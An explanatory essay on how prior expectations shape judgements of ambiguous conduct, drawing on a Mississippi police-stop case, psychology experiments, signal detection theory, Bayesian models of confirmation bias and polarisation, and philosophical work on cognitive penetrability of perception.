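# How prior expectations shape the interpretation of ambiguous behaviour

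## What an ambiguous act is and where expectations enter

An ambiguous act is conduct that fits an innocent explanation and a suspicious one about equally well. People who see such an act usually settle on one explanation, and they often rely on a prior expectation, which is what they already believed about the person, the person's group or the place. Police officers, jurors, referees and teachers all do this, and software that screens recorded behaviour can show the same tendency. Relying on an expectation may be sound inference or error, and the everyday word "bias" does not distinguish between the two.

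On a Saturday evening in February 2017, two men sat in a parked Cadillac outside an open convenience store in Jackson, Mississippi. A police officer watched them for ten to fifteen seconds, neither man got out, and five or six patrol cars closed in around them. Jones (2021), writing for a divided federal appeals court in *United States of America versus Otha Ray Flowers*, upheld the stop and described the men as "dawdling" out of view of the people inside, perhaps casing the shop or waiting to prey on its customers. Judge Jennifer Elrod, dissenting, thought they could have been finishing a conversation, answering text messages or curiously watching a line of police cars go by. The Justice Department later stressed that the men had parked in the space farthest from the cross-street, facing solid brick, while Elrod counted only five or six spaces in the whole lot.

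The defence lawyers' *Application for Extension of Time* (2021) calls conduct ambiguous if it is "consistent with lawful or unlawful behavior". This definition is broad enough to include buying a ladder, which is consistent with planning a burglary. In a stricter sense, an act is ambiguous if its likelihood ratio, the probability of the act if the person is guilty divided by its probability if the person is innocent, is close to one. Running out of a shop with the alarm ringing has a high ratio. Sitting in a car for ten seconds has a ratio close to one, because robbers do it and so do people in the middle of a conversation. Much of the dispute over the parking space was about this ratio. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief on new evidence, an act with a ratio of exactly one should leave an observer as suspicious as before. So if the officer's suspicion rose during those seconds,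 either something other than the sitting raised it, or he interpreted the sitting as more than just sitting.

### Four points of entry

An expectation can change what observers look at and see, what they think the act is, what motive they infer, and how suspicious they must be before they respond.

People must notice behaviour before they can judge it. The Jackson officers were on that street because a supervisor had sent them to an area with recent violent crime and burglaries. Two men in a car across town could have sat there all evening without anyone judging them. A cue can also direct attention within a single scene. In *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, Silva, Garrido and Soares (2024) showed 71 people flickering dots that traced the movements of two figures, who were quarrelling in some scenes and not in others. Beforehand, a face appeared in an upper corner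 of the screen, and participants understood that it was reacting to the figures. They looked at the figures sooner when the face was afraid than when it was neutral. To detect this kind of effect, researchers have to track gaze or compare the people an observer noticed with everyone the observer could have noticed. The remedy is to change where patrols go and which camera feeds people watch.

An observer has to decide what an ambiguous act was, such as "pausing" or "loitering". The psychologist Yaacov Trope argued in 1986 that people do this before they judge anyone's character. An onlooker who sees a woman weeping in a corridor, for example, has to decide whether she is miserable or overjoyed before inferring anything about her. In *Stereotypes and Tacit Inference*, Dunning and Sherman (1997) based five experiments on this idea. One of their sentences described two people having a fight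 in a restaurant after a few drinks. Some students read that the two were lumberjacks, and others that they were marriage counsellors. A later memory test included altered sentences, in which the fight became a fist fight or a quarrel. In the first experiment, which had only ten participants, students wrongly recognised 35% of the altered sentences that matched the stereotype and 15% of those that clashed with it.

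To check whether students were just guessing whatever sounded plausible, Dunning and Sherman gave some of them sentences without the ambiguous phrase. Those students falsely recognised 6% of either kind, against 46% and 28% among students who had read the ambiguous originals. In another experiment, hints that matched the stereotype helped students recall 64% of the original sentences, while hints that clashed with it helped them recall only 28%, which suggests that they had filled in the missing detail while reading. Students who scored low on a sexism questionnaire made the gender version of the mistake about as often as high scorers did. These experiments tested memory for sentences, not street scenes, but an officer who fills in details the same way will sincerely report loitering as something he saw. Good intentions do little to prevent this. It works better to have observers write down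 who stood where, and for how long, before anyone names the act.

Observers who agree on the act can still disagree about the motive. Nobody in the Jackson case denied that two men sat in a car and stayed there, but people disagreed about why. In daily life, an observer can often resolve such a doubt by asking. In another sentence that Dunning and Sherman used, people feel that a speaker's statements were untrue. Readers lean towards lying if the speaker is a politician and towards an honest mistake if the speaker is a physicist. Dunning and Sherman treat this as part of identification too, and the border between act and motive is blurry, but an experiment they describe shows why the distinction is useful. In 1993, Kunda and Sherman-Williams asked people what they pictured on reading that someone "hit someone who annoyed him". For a construction worker, people pictured a punch thrown at a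 coworker; for a housewife, they pictured something milder, such as spanking a naughty child. Once the researchers took account of the act that people had pictured, the two characters no longer differed in how aggressive they seemed, so the stereotype had affected the judgement of character only by changing the pictured act. To test for an effect on motive alone, a researcher must therefore specify the act in detail.

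The threshold is the degree of suspicion at which an observer acts, for example by stopping or flagging someone. Two shop guards may both put the chance of a theft at one in ten, yet one walks over while the other keeps watching, because their thresholds differ. A common rule would bring them into line, such as the "reasonable suspicion" that US law requires for a brief stop, which is a lower standard than it requires for an arrest. But a stricter rule does little to correct an observer who mistook a quarrel for a fist fight, since that observer believes the evidence is ample.

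An expectation can enter at one of these points and be absent at another. For *Police Officers' Decision Making and Discretion* (2004), Alpert, Dunham and colleagues sent observers out with patrol officers in Savannah, Georgia, for 132 eight-hour shifts in 2002. The observers asked about every moment of doubt, even a visible double take. Officers became suspicious 174 times and made a stop in 103 of those cases. Once they were suspicious, the person's race, sex, age and apparent class made no significant difference to whether they made the stop. But according to the National Institute of Justice's summary of an article from the same project, minority status was a significant factor in suspicions based on something other than behaviour. A researcher who checked only how often suspicion led to a stop would have missed this. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a single city and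 relies on officers who knew they were being watched to report their own reasons.

### Where expectations come from

Expectations come from the group an observer puts someone in, the person's own reputation or record, the place, and any label that an official or a machine has attached. The Savannah officers attributed 66% of their suspicions to behaviour, 18% to information from a dispatcher or colleague, nearly 10% to time and place, and nearly 6% to the appearance of a person or vehicle. These figures are only a rough guide to the role of expectations, because the behaviour category included many traffic offences, which leave little to interpret, but also people who looked nervous or seemed to avoid the police, and an expectation can determine whether an officer sees someone as nervous.

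An observer learns little about an individual from a group category or a place, because the same expectation applies to everyone in the group or on the street, including residents. The two can also combine, as when some Savannah officers found white people in Black neighbourhoods suspicious because of the mismatch. A personal record is a better basis for suspicion because it is individuating information, meaning facts about this particular person, but it can justify a suspicion only if the observer knew it at the time. The Jackson police discovered that one of the men had an outstanding arrest warrant after they had ordered him out of the car, so the warrant cannot explain why they approached.

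A label is a judgement that somebody else has already made, such as a bulletin to look out for a certain car or an alert from an automated monitor (software, including AI models, that judges whether recorded actions are suspicious). It often arrives without the evidence behind it, and the person who receives it may not know whether it rests on a witness or on the same neighbourhood reputation that he already had in mind. Alpert and colleagues found that officers made a stop in only 34% of the suspicions that began with information from others, against 75% of those that began with behaviour. When they did stop someone on such information, they patted the person down 82% of the time, against 16% where behaviour had prompted the suspicion. The percentages imply only about eleven stops based on information from others. In those stops, 45% of suspects resisted. The bulletins may well have picked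 out more dangerous people, or the suspects may have been reacting to how the officers approached them, and these figures cannot separate the two explanations.

### Counting right and wrong suspicions

The base rate is how common the suspected wrongdoing is among the people under observation. If one parked car in a thousand holds a robber, most people who do something fairly suspicious in a parked car are still innocent. Any decision to act or hold back has four possible outcomes. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) describes them using signal detection theory, a framework for making decisions on unclear evidence. One of its examples is a scowl, which can mean a threat or hard concentration.

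| | The person is guilty | The person is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| The observer acts | Correct detection | False alarm |
| The observer holds back | Missed detection | Correct rejection |

A false alarm is an innocent act or person that the observer judged suspicious. In policing, the hit rate is the share of stops, searches or alerts that turn up what the observer suspected, which uses only the top row. In psychology, "hit rate" often means the share of the guilty whom the observer catches, which uses the left-hand column. An officer who searches only the most blatant cases has a high hit rate in the policing sense but a low one in the psychological sense, because most of the guilty drive away.

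False alarms can rise for two reasons. The observer may have lowered the threshold for acting, in which case correct detections rise too, because the observer now acts against more people, both guilty and innocent. Or the observer may have become worse at telling the guilty from the innocent, in which case false alarms rise with no gain in correct detections. Signal detection researchers call the threshold the criterion, and the ability to tell the two groups apart sensitivity or discrimination (which here does not mean unfair treatment). More observation or better information improves discrimination, while a new rule about when to act changes only the criterion.

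In the experiment with the flickering figures, Silva and colleagues measured both criterion and sensitivity. A fearful face lowered the criterion, so participants were readier to call a scene aggressive, but it did not change their sensitivity. The face did not predict the answer, since it appeared equally often before quarrels and before harmless exchanges. Participants may have accepted less certainty, or they may have wanted as much certainty as ever but started from a stronger expectation, so that weaker evidence was enough. Both would produce the same pattern of correct and incorrect answers. A further analysis, based on response times, hinted at a third possibility, that evidence of aggression built up faster after a fearful face and evidence of harmlessness built up faster after a neutral one. Silva and colleagues call that analysis exploratory because they had not designed the task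 for it.

When police search drivers, the same confusion can hide unfair treatment or make fair treatment look unfair. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine white drivers of two easily distinguishable types, with either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers with either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with more than a 10% chance, whatever their race, will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. Anyone who saw only those hit rates would wrongly conclude that the officers had set a lower bar for searching black drivers.

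In their other invented example, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% and 44% of those they search. These figures are consistent with red drivers facing the lower search threshold (30% against 35%). They are equally consistent with blue drivers facing the lower one (25% against 30%), provided that guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart among the blue. This could happen because, as Simoiu and colleagues point out, innocent people who expect the police to suspect them may become nervous and evasive, and so look guilty. Suspicion can therefore make a group harder to read even if no one's threshold changes. Simoiu and colleagues propose a "threshold test", also described in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017), which estimates the threshold and the spread of risk in each group together.

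### Working without the right answer

Filling in the four boxes requires knowing who was guilty, and outside a laboratory hardly anyone does. The Jackson police found a revolver and a small bag of marijuana, but neither shows whether the men were casing the shop. The bottom row is even harder to fill in, because officers can record a find only where they searched, so a guilty driver they waved on looks the same in the records as an innocent one.

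One way round this is to hold the act constant and vary only the expectation, as Dunning and Sherman did with the lumberjacks and the marriage counsellors. If judgements shift when only the stated identity or source changes, that is a label effect, and it can be detected without knowing the right answer. But a label effect is not in itself a mistake. If lumberjacks really do come to blows more often than marriage counsellors, a reader who pictures the lumberjacks in a physical fight is making a reasonable guess, and is wrong only if they later remember that guess as something the sentence stated.

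Researchers can also use search results to see who was actually guilty or innocent, but only among people whom an observer had already picked out. Each of those people also behaved slightly differently, so researchers can't tell from the records how the same officer would have treated the same ten seconds of behaviour from somebody else.

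## Formal models of belief and ambiguous evidence

The builder of a formal model decides how informative each act is, and so knows what an observer should believe after seeing it. Nobody outside the Jackson shop had that advantage. Economists and psychologists have used it to find when relying on an expectation stops being sound inference.

### Using a prior correctly

Suppose that a man walks along a row of parked cars and looks through the windows. A car thief would do this with probability 0.6. An innocent visitor, who may have forgotten where he parked, would do it with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.3, which is 2. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance of guilt set against the chance of innocence:

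odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

Suppose a thief is twice as likely as an innocent visitor to walk through a car park in a particular way. Seeing a man walk this way doubles the odds that he is a thief. If a guard believes that one visitor in 1,000 is a thief, the odds rise from 1:999 to 2:999, a probability of about 0.2%. In a car park where one visitor in 100 is a thief, they rise from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. If a reliable colleague has already pointed the man out and the guard puts the chance at 60%, the same walk raises it to 75%.

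All three guards have reasoned correctly, though one now thinks the man is almost certainly harmless and another thinks he is probably a thief. They agree on how strong the evidence is, since the act doubled the odds for each of them, and they differ only in what they believed beforehand. Whether those prior beliefs were accurate depends on the base rate, and seeing the act doesn't correct them, so a guard whose initial estimate is ten times too high ends with an estimate about ten times too high.

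Leaving out the prior doesn't solve the problem. A guard who learns that thieves are twice as likely as other visitors to behave this way, and concludes that the man is probably a thief, has in effect assumed that half of all visitors steal cars. This assumption leads to more false suspicions the more people someone watches.

### Counting an expectation twice

An expectation can also help an observer decide what an unclear act was. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, give the example of a teacher marking an exam answer that could be read as muddled or as correct but badly put. It is reasonable for the teacher to take into account how well the student has understood the material so far, and to give a strong student the benefit of the doubt. The mistake comes later, if the teacher looks at the marks and takes them as further proof that the strong student is better. The marks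 already contain the teacher's opinion. This is double counting: using an expectation to interpret an act, then treating the interpretation as fresh evidence for the expectation. (Philosophers disagree about whether a perception that suspicion has coloured can justify a belief at all, but the arithmetic goes wrong whichever of them is right.)

The error of interpreting ambiguous evidence to fit a current belief grows quickly. For example, two guards watch the same man on a screen. One thinks it 60% likely that he is a thief, and the other thinks it 40% likely. He then does five things, such as checking his phone or turning back the way he came, that thieves and innocent visitors do equally often, so neither guard's estimate should change. Instead, each guard interprets every act to fit what they already believe. The suspicious guard treats each act as twice as likely to come from a thief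 as from an innocent visitor, and the trusting guard treats it as half as likely. After all five acts, the suspicious guard thinks it about 98% likely that the man is a thief, and the trusting guard about 2%.

| | Start | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Act 4 | Act 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious guard | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Trusting guard | 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% | 4% | 2% |

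Each guard could list five separate observations in support of their view without inventing anything. The strength of the first impression hardly matters. A guard who started at 51% would finish at 97%, because nearly all of the final certainty comes from how the guard codes the observations.

### Rabin and Schrag's model of first impressions

People's actions usually carry some information, and observers do not misinterpret all of them. Rabin and Schrag therefore modelled an observer who reads most evidence correctly. The observer is choosing between two hypotheses, here that a man is guilty or innocent, and initially thinks them equally likely. Signals arrive one after another, and each points to the truth with probability θ, which is greater than one half. The observer always reads a signal correctly if it agrees with the current belief, but misreads a contradictory signal as agreeing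 with probability q. The observer is unaware of this bias and applies Bayes' rule correctly to the signals as read.

Suppose that the man is innocent but the observer has come to lean towards guilt. A signal points to guilt with probability 1 − θ, and the observer reads it correctly. It points to innocence with probability θ, and the observer misreads a share q of those signals. So the proportion of all signals that look like signs of guilt is

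(1 − θ) + qθ

If that proportion is greater than one half, the observer's belief tends to drift further towards guilt, although the man is innocent. Setting (1 − θ) + qθ > 1/2 and solving for q gives

q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

When signals are right 70% of the time, θ is 0.7 and the condition is q > 0.286, so an observer who misreads more than two in seven contrary signals will, on average, grow surer of a false first impression as evidence accumulates. At q = 0.5, the observer reads 65% of the signals as signs of guilt, even though 70% of them point to innocence.

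A run of contrary signals can still correct an observer whose belief is drifting towards the wrong conclusion. If θ = 0.7, q = 0.5 and observers start at 50–50, the first signal misleads them 30% of the time. The standard result for a random walk then gives them a 54% chance (0.35 divided by 0.65) of ever getting back to 50–50, so about 14% of all observers go wrong and never return. The first signal is correct 70% of the time, and about 58% of all observers move towards the truth and never return to 50–50. The remaining 28% or so do return, and face the same probabilities again. Eventually, about 19% of observers become practically certain that an innocent man is guilty, and no amount of further evidence of the same kind changes their minds.

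This is Rabin and Schrag's main result. Without misreading, unlimited evidence always leads to the truth. With q below the borderline, it still does. Above the borderline, permanent certainty in the wrong hypothesis has a positive probability, which they calculated for several cases:

| Share of contrary signals misread | Signals right 60% of the time | Right 67% | Right 75% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
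| 25% | 18% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 33% | 26% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 34% | 24% | 13% | 2% |
| 75% | 38% | 31% | 22% | 8% |

The left side of the table matters most for ambiguous acts. As θ falls towards one half, the borderline for q falls to zero, and the chance of ending up certain and wrong rises towards 50%. So when conduct reveals very little, even a slight tendency to misread it is enough to produce confident opinions that are about as accurate as a coin toss. Rabin and Schrag caution that people may not pay attention to such weak feedback.

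An observer who initially suspects the innocent man is more likely to become permanently certain of his guilt. If the observer begins 70% sure that he is guilty, the formula puts the chance of this permanent false certainty at about 57%, with θ and q at 0.7 and 0.5 as before. This result is relevant to officers who learn of a person's label or reputation before meeting them.

An outsider can also use the model to correct for an observer's bias. Suppose signals are right 75% of the time, and an observer who misreads 95% of contrary signals reports four signs of guilt and three of innocence. The observer puts the chance of guilt at 75%, but an outsider who knows about the misreading should put it at about 39%. While leaning towards guilt, the observer would have read almost anything as a sign of it, so those signs are weak evidence. The observer saw the signs of innocence despite the bias,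 so they are probably real. With a bias this strong, such mixed records occur in only a little over 0.5% of cases, but they are common with milder bias and weaker signals. When signals are right 60% of the time (θ = 0.6) and observers misread half of contrary signals (q = 0.5), about 27% of observers hold an opinion after 50 signals that an informed outsider would reverse. Even so, an outsider who knows only which hypothesis the observer favours should favour it too, with less confidence. An observer who has only recently changed sides is probably not confident enough, having spent most of the time misreading evidence for the view they now hold.

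Rabin and Schrag assumed values of q for illustration and did not estimate them from anyone's behaviour. They also kept q constant, though they would expect people to misread more as they grow surer. They distinguish misreading from ceasing to look, which they think a sensible observer might do once further attention is not worthwhile. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) develops a related idea, with a decision-maker who follows Bayes' rule but incurs a cost to process information. At some levels of cost, the decision-maker's beliefs show a confirming pattern even though the model includes no misreading. An officer who stops watching after ten seconds may be saving effort, and the resulting opinion will be hard to change, but the officer will not become surer of it with every passing car.

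### Storing the interpretation and losing the act

Rabin and Schrag do not explain why anyone would misread a contrary signal, but Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) suggest a reason in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. In their model, some signals are clear and others are open to interpretation. The observer interprets an unclear signal when it arrives, remembers only that interpretation, and later uses it to update their beliefs.

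In their worked example, one person thinks hypothesis A is 75% likely and another thinks it is 25% likely. A clear signal is right two times in three, so it doubles or halves the odds of A. Both people observe the same twelve moments, which contain three clear signals for A, two clear signals for B, five unclear signals and two moments with no information. Unclear signals are equally common whichever hypothesis is true, so anyone with a full memory would ignore them. That would leave the two people at 86% and 40%, both slightly more inclined towards A than before. Instead, the first person counts all five unclear signals as evidence for A and ends above 99%, while the second counts them as evidence for B and ends at 2%.

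The order of the evidence also affects the final belief. A person who starts out 55% confident in A and sees the twelve moments in the original sequence finishes at about 99%. The same person finishes at about 7% if the two clear signs for B come first, then the unclear ones, and then the three clear signs for A.

Fryer and colleagues prove that acting on the likelier reading of an unclear sign is close to the best available rule for someone who cares mostly about immediate decisions, such as a guard who has to choose now whether to walk over. It is a poor rule for someone who wants to learn. A patient observer with the same limited memory would do better to code unclear signs by tossing a coin for a while, and to follow the favoured hypothesis only after enough clear evidence had come in. An observer who could record signs as "unclear" would not need to toss a coin.

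Two observers who start on opposite sides can disagree permanently if the share of unclear signals exceeds (p − 1/2)/p, where p is the accuracy of a clear signal. This is Rabin and Schrag's condition in different notation, and with p = 0.7 the threshold is again 0.286. In their model, though, the threshold applies to a defect in the observer, while here it applies to the evidence. An observer who judges shoplifters caught on film accurately may badly misjudge people loitering, because most of what loiterers do is unclear. As the unclear share approaches 100%, permanent polarisation becomes practically certain.

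A second version of the model replaces the two hypotheses with a scale, such as how aggressive someone is. The observer shifts each new impression towards the current opinion before averaging it in. If the starting opinion and each impression are equally reliable, correct averaging steadily reduces the starting opinion's share of the weight, to 1/101 after a hundred impressions. Under double updating, the starting opinion keeps about half of the weight however many impressions follow, and the first impression keeps a sixth.

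Fryer and colleagues tested these ideas online with 608 people. Participants rated, from −8 to +8, how sure they were that human activity causes rising temperatures, or that the death penalty deters murder. They then read six summaries of real research on the question, judged what each one showed, and gave their opinion again. Earlier raters had found two summaries clearly supportive, two clearly opposed and two in between. Participants read the summaries in the light of their views. Their interpretations differed by 0.8 of a standard deviation between one end of the range of opinion and the other, which the researchers say is consistent with Bayes' rule. The distinctive prediction is that opinions should become more extreme after balanced reading, and 55.1% of participants moved further from the average opinion on at least one topic. On a stricter count, which measured distance from the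 neutral midpoint, the figure was 45.6%.

That evidence is weaker than "over half" suggests. On each topic separately, 32.9% moved outwards. If moving outwards on one topic were unrelated to moving outwards on the other, about 55% would do so at least once, almost exactly the observed figure. So the experiment gives little evidence that certain people tend to polarise. Some of the movement would also occur because people give slightly different answers when asked the same thing twice, and there was no comparison group that read nothing relevant. Opinions as a whole spread out significantly on climate change but not on the death penalty.

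Another result fits neither model. Participants interpreted summaries of research that agreed with them as more supportive than they were, but appeared to read opposing research fairly accurately. Rabin and Schrag's observer does the reverse, misreading only the evidence that opposes its belief. Fryer and colleagues think their sample may have been too small to settle the question.

A study of financial advice gives better support to the idea of limited memory. In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) examined how clients' first impressions of an adviser affect what they later learn and how much they will pay. They report that almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with a limited-memory model in which people use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe. Consistency with a model is only modest evidence for it, and the participants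 were judging advice, which is quite different from judging a stranger's movements.

### Why sound reasoners can also move apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two people who disagree can see the same evidence and both become surer without either of them double counting it. For example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks that Smith has the white pieces and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks that Jones has them and concludes that Jones is. They agree about the board and about what good chess looks like, but the evidence has a different likelihood ratio for each of them because they make different background assumptions.

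Jern and colleagues worked out when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions, even though they agree about how everything in a situation is connected and differ only in their priors. If the background assumptions affect the evidence only by making the hypothesis more or less likely, both people's beliefs must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions when a third factor affects the evidence by another route. The colour of Smith's pieces is one such factor, because it changes how the board should be interpreted but doesn't affect how good Smith is at chess.

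Nervousness near a patrol car works the same way. Suppose half of all guilty people look nervous when they see one. Among innocent people, 20% look nervous in places where the police rarely stop anyone, and 70% do in places where the police often stop people for no good reason. Officer Adams is 90% sure that stops are rare here, so Adams expects 25% of innocent people to look nervous, which gives nervousness a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of guilt. Officer Baker is 90% sure that unjustified stops are common here, expects 65% of innocent people to look nervous, and gets a ratio of 0.77. If Adams initially thought a person was 60% likely to be guilty and Baker thought 40%, one nervous glance moves them to 75% and 34%. Their estimates are now further apart, as the guards' were about the man on the screen, but neither officer has counted any evidence twice. They diverge because they disagree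 about how the police treat people in that neighbourhood, which could be checked.

The most famous demonstration of polarisation can be read the same way. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with conflicting results, and each side became more convinced of its view. Lord and his colleagues did not object to people trusting the study that fitted their views, but they called it a "sin" to use evidence judged in that way to strengthen the belief that had guided the judgement. Jern and colleagues reply that even this can be legitimate. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters, but thinks that most experts disagree with her. She believes that studies usually come out right if the experts are right, but come out either way if the experts are mistaken and let their views affect the research.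 Conflicting results therefore suggest to her that the experts are mistaken, and on Jern and colleagues' figures her confidence should rise to about 88%. Bob holds the opposite views about both deterrence and the experts, so his confidence that the death penalty deters should fall from 20% to 12%.

Alice avoids double counting because she weighs both studies in a single calculation and still allows that the unwelcome one may be right. If she threw it out and then counted the welcome one at full strength, she would end up more certain than the two studies warrant. The two approaches differ in how far they move her belief, but an observer can't tell them apart without knowing what she assumed about the experts. Jern and colleagues do not claim to know what the participants in the 1979 study assumed, but they point out that Lord and his colleagues did not know either.

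One experiment supplied the prior assumptions by showing 417 participants a chart of how common four invented diseases were, two in each of two classes. Participants judged which class a patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. For some, one result pointed to the most common disease in the more likely class and the other to a rare disease in the other class. The second result was probably wrong, so these participants should have become more confident. Others saw results that should have made them less confident. A control group saw results that named only the class. In the version that asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident when they should have, compared with 22% in the control group, and 63% became less confident when they should have, compared with 39%. People therefore respond to the structure of the evidence rather than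 following a fixed habit of confirming what they already believe. But more than half of those who should have become more confident did not, and when participants were not asked which test was more likely to be accurate, the most common response in that group was to become less confident.

Danenberg (2025) shows in *Bayesian Polarization* that one shared piece of evidence cannot push two sound reasoners' whole range of expectations in opposite directions if they agree on what the evidence means and are judging a single question with an ordered range of answers, such as how dangerous a man is. With several linked questions, it can. His example concerns economic and immigration policy, but the same reasoning applies to two police officers judging two men in a car. One officer puts the chance that each man is a robber at 62.5%, and the other puts it at 37.5%. Both officers then learn that the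 men are acting together, so that either both are robbers or neither is. On Danenberg's figures, the first officer rises to 75% for each man and the second falls to 25%, although the news favours neither guilt nor innocence. If the evidence eventually distinguishes the true state of affairs from every alternative, sound reasoners who started with open minds will converge on the truth, whereas Rabin and Schrag's observer may not.

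### Data that would separate the two

Measuring people's opinions before and after they see the same evidence is not enough to distinguish double counting from different background assumptions. Fryer and colleagues concede this about their own experiment, since a researcher can always imagine a richer set of prior beliefs that would make a participant's answers rational. But a researcher can ask about those beliefs in advance. If Adams and Baker each write down how many innocent people they expect to look nervous, anyone can work out how much one glance should change their opinions.

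Random assignment also helps, because people who arrive at a laboratory with opposite opinions may also have different habits of interpretation, which they would apply regardless of their opinions. Rabin and Schrag therefore put more trust in experiments that create the expectation, such as John Darley and Paget Gross's 1983 study, which varied what students heard about a schoolgirl's background before they watched her answer questions.

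A researcher can also change the order of events, since independent signals should lead to the same conclusion in any sequence. Jern and colleagues say their account of rational polarisation cannot explain order effects. Someone whose final belief is 99% or 7% depending on which signals came first is storing interpretations of the signals rather than the signals themselves.

The most direct way to test how expectations affect interpretation is to have people see the evidence before they know whom it concerns. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023), in *Seeing What Is Representative*, did this with 241 people and a deliberately neutral task. In each of 75 rounds, participants estimated the score of an imaginary person from an "orange" group, with an average of 60, or a "green" group, with an average of 40. A grid showed the true score as a number of black dots for a quarter of a second. Nobody could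 count the dots in that time, so it was sensible to use the group average. But participants who learned the group first relied on the average too much. They overestimated orange scores and underestimated green ones, and still did so in the second half of the session, after dozens of rounds with feedback.

When the dots came first and the group afterwards, this distortion disappeared with experience. Participants still gave the group average about as much weight in their estimates, so the change of order removed the misreading but not the legitimate use of the prior. The distortion also disappeared among people who dealt with only one group throughout. Esponda and colleagues therefore think it comes from contrasting the groups, and they found no general tendency for people to see what they already believe. Their result shows that experiments can separate the use of a prior from its misuse,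 but it does not confirm Rabin and Schrag's particular account of the misuse.

Repeated reports of an observer's beliefs can be used to detect unsound reasoning even when nobody can control what the observer sees. A sound reasoner cannot expect to become more suspicious. Suppose an officer puts the chance of guilt at 60%. The beliefs the officer might hold after the next act, weighted by how likely each is, must average 60%, so anything that would raise suspicion has to be balanced by something that would lower it. The suspicious guard at the screen breaks this rule, since every possible act would have made her more suspicious. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green, and they regard this pattern as proof of irrationality.

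Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a statistical test. They measure movement by adding up the squares of each change in belief, and uncertainty by multiplying the probability of guilt by the probability of innocence. For sound reasoners, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. The guard whose belief in guilt rose from 60% to 98% without ever falling has a total movement of 0.04, while her uncertainty fell by 0.22. One such record could be luck, so the test needs many observers or many cases, with beliefs recorded at every step. Police records normally lack this detail because they contain only one statement of suspicion, written after the stop.

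The test can also detect beliefs that move too much. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied it to a national survey of Americans' wage expectations and found that movement was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty. Expectations changed far more than people's growing knowledge justified, and simulations suggested that measurement error could not explain all of the excess. A failure to follow Bayes' rule is therefore not in itself evidence that people cling to first impressions.

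Some philosophers doubt that predictable changes of belief are always irrational. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst accepts that people's opinions often move in directions they could have foreseen, and that the usual rational models don't explain this, even when they allow for different background assumptions. But Dorst thinks such changes can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, which disputes the argument, explains that evidence is ambiguous in Dorst's sense when it is rational to be unsure what one should conclude from it. Bayes' rule assumes that an observer knows how likely an act is from a guilty person and from an innocent one, but an officer who watches two men in a parked car for ten seconds may have no clear idea of either probability.

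## Philosophical arguments about suspicion and charity

Philosophers have argued, mostly through invented cases, about two questions that Bayes' rule does not settle. One is whether an impression counts as evidence when suspicion helped to produce it. The other is whether people owe each other a more charitable interpretation than the probabilities support. Suppose that Nora, a guest at a crowded party, is watching from the hall as a man at the coat rack goes through the pockets of a dark coat. He may be looking for his own keys or for someone else's wallet.

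### When suspicion changes how a person looks

Suspecting someone can change how their behaviour looks, and the suspicion can then seem to be confirmed by what one sees. Susanna Siegel (2011) gives the standard example in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When they meet, this belief makes his face look angry to her, and she takes that as further proof. Siegel compares this to a gossip circle, in which Jill tells Jack a rumour, Jack forgets who told him, and Jill counts him as a second source when he repeats it to her. Jill is also double counting when she treats Jack's angry look as proof, but she may not realise it because her belief affects him as she sees him.

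Siegel argues against dogmatism, a theory of perception on which, if something looks a certain way to you and you have no reason to distrust the look, you have some justification for believing it is that way. James Pryor, who defended the theory in 2000, accepted that someone who takes an object for a carrot may see it as more orange than they otherwise would. He thought this made no difference, because how people come to have an experience is a separate issue from what the experience justifies. Michael Huemer defends a similar principle and regards it as true in every possible world.

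Siegel objects that this is too lenient on Jill, who ought to have suspended judgement before she saw Jack. If the dogmatists are right, one look at his face entitles her to believe that he is angry, even though her own unfounded belief made him look angry to her. A dogmatist could reply that if a freak event in the brain made someone see a red cube that wasn't there, it would still be reasonable for that person to believe the cube was there. Siegel answers that vanity, confusion and stubbornness are not much like freak events, because we hold people responsible for them.

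Dogmatists could also add a rule that an experience justifies nothing by itself if it matches what the viewer already believed. But people nearly always have expectations, and someone who expects chairs in a classroom can surely still learn that there are some by looking. A narrower rule would discount an experience only if the viewer could notice that a belief had shaped it. That rule doesn't apply to Jill if she can't tell that her belief has shaped what she sees. It also discounts experiences that learning has improved. Siegel mentions the radiologist who sees a tumour where others see a grey blur, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception* adds an expert to whom a pebble looks like gold.

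In her later book, *The Rationality of Perception*, Siegel holds that an experience like Jill's can itself be irrational, a view she summarises in the blog post *1. An epistemic puzzle*. *Experience and Epistemic Structure* explains that, on this view, the angry look gives Jill less support from the start than an ordinary look would, rather than giving her a good reason that something else then cancels.

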